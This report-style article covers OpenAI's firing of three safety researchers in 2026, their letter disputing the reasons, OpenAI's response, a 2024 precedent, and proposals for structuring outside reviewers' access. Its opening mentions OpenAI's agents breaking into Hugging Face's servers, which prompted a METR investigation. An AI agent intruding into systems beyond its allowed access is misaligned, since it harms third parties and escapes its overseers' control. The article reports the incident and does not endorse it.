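By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and the company had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

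The three published a letter on 8 October, and each described the reason OpenAI had given:

- Korbak said the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets. He denied it. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
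- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had needed access for recruiting and had later asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so.

They also denied giving The Information its story about Astra. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what outside reviewers could see.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that they had broken the policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and would keep bringing in outside reviewers. METR declined to comment on the firings.

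OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule about confidential information while trying to help a reviewer, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. OpenAI may also be unable to describe some violations without revealing the information it wants to protect. But if employees don't know what their colleagues did wrong, they may avoid even permitted conversations with reviewers.

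Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who wanted stricter secrecy than OpenAI had, later said that the alleged leak was a planning document on safety. He said he had shared it with three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive details.

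Tighter security could make such disputes more common. At RAND's level 4, a lab monitors the messages and meetings of staff who know its most important methods and investigates unusual patterns. A researcher who spends weeks answering an outside reviewer's questions would look unusual. Level 2 already protects employees who report security concerns, but doesn't settle what they may tell a reviewer.

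A lab could treat outside reviewers like any other group allowed to see some of its secrets, with named members, confidentiality agreements and a written list of what they may see. A record of each exchange would help the lab trace a leak and help an employee show that a disclosure was allowed. METR, for example, could then test OpenAI's monitoring without learning every detail of how the company trains its models. But OpenAI would still decide what went on the list, so METR could miss a risk in a part of the system it didn't know about.
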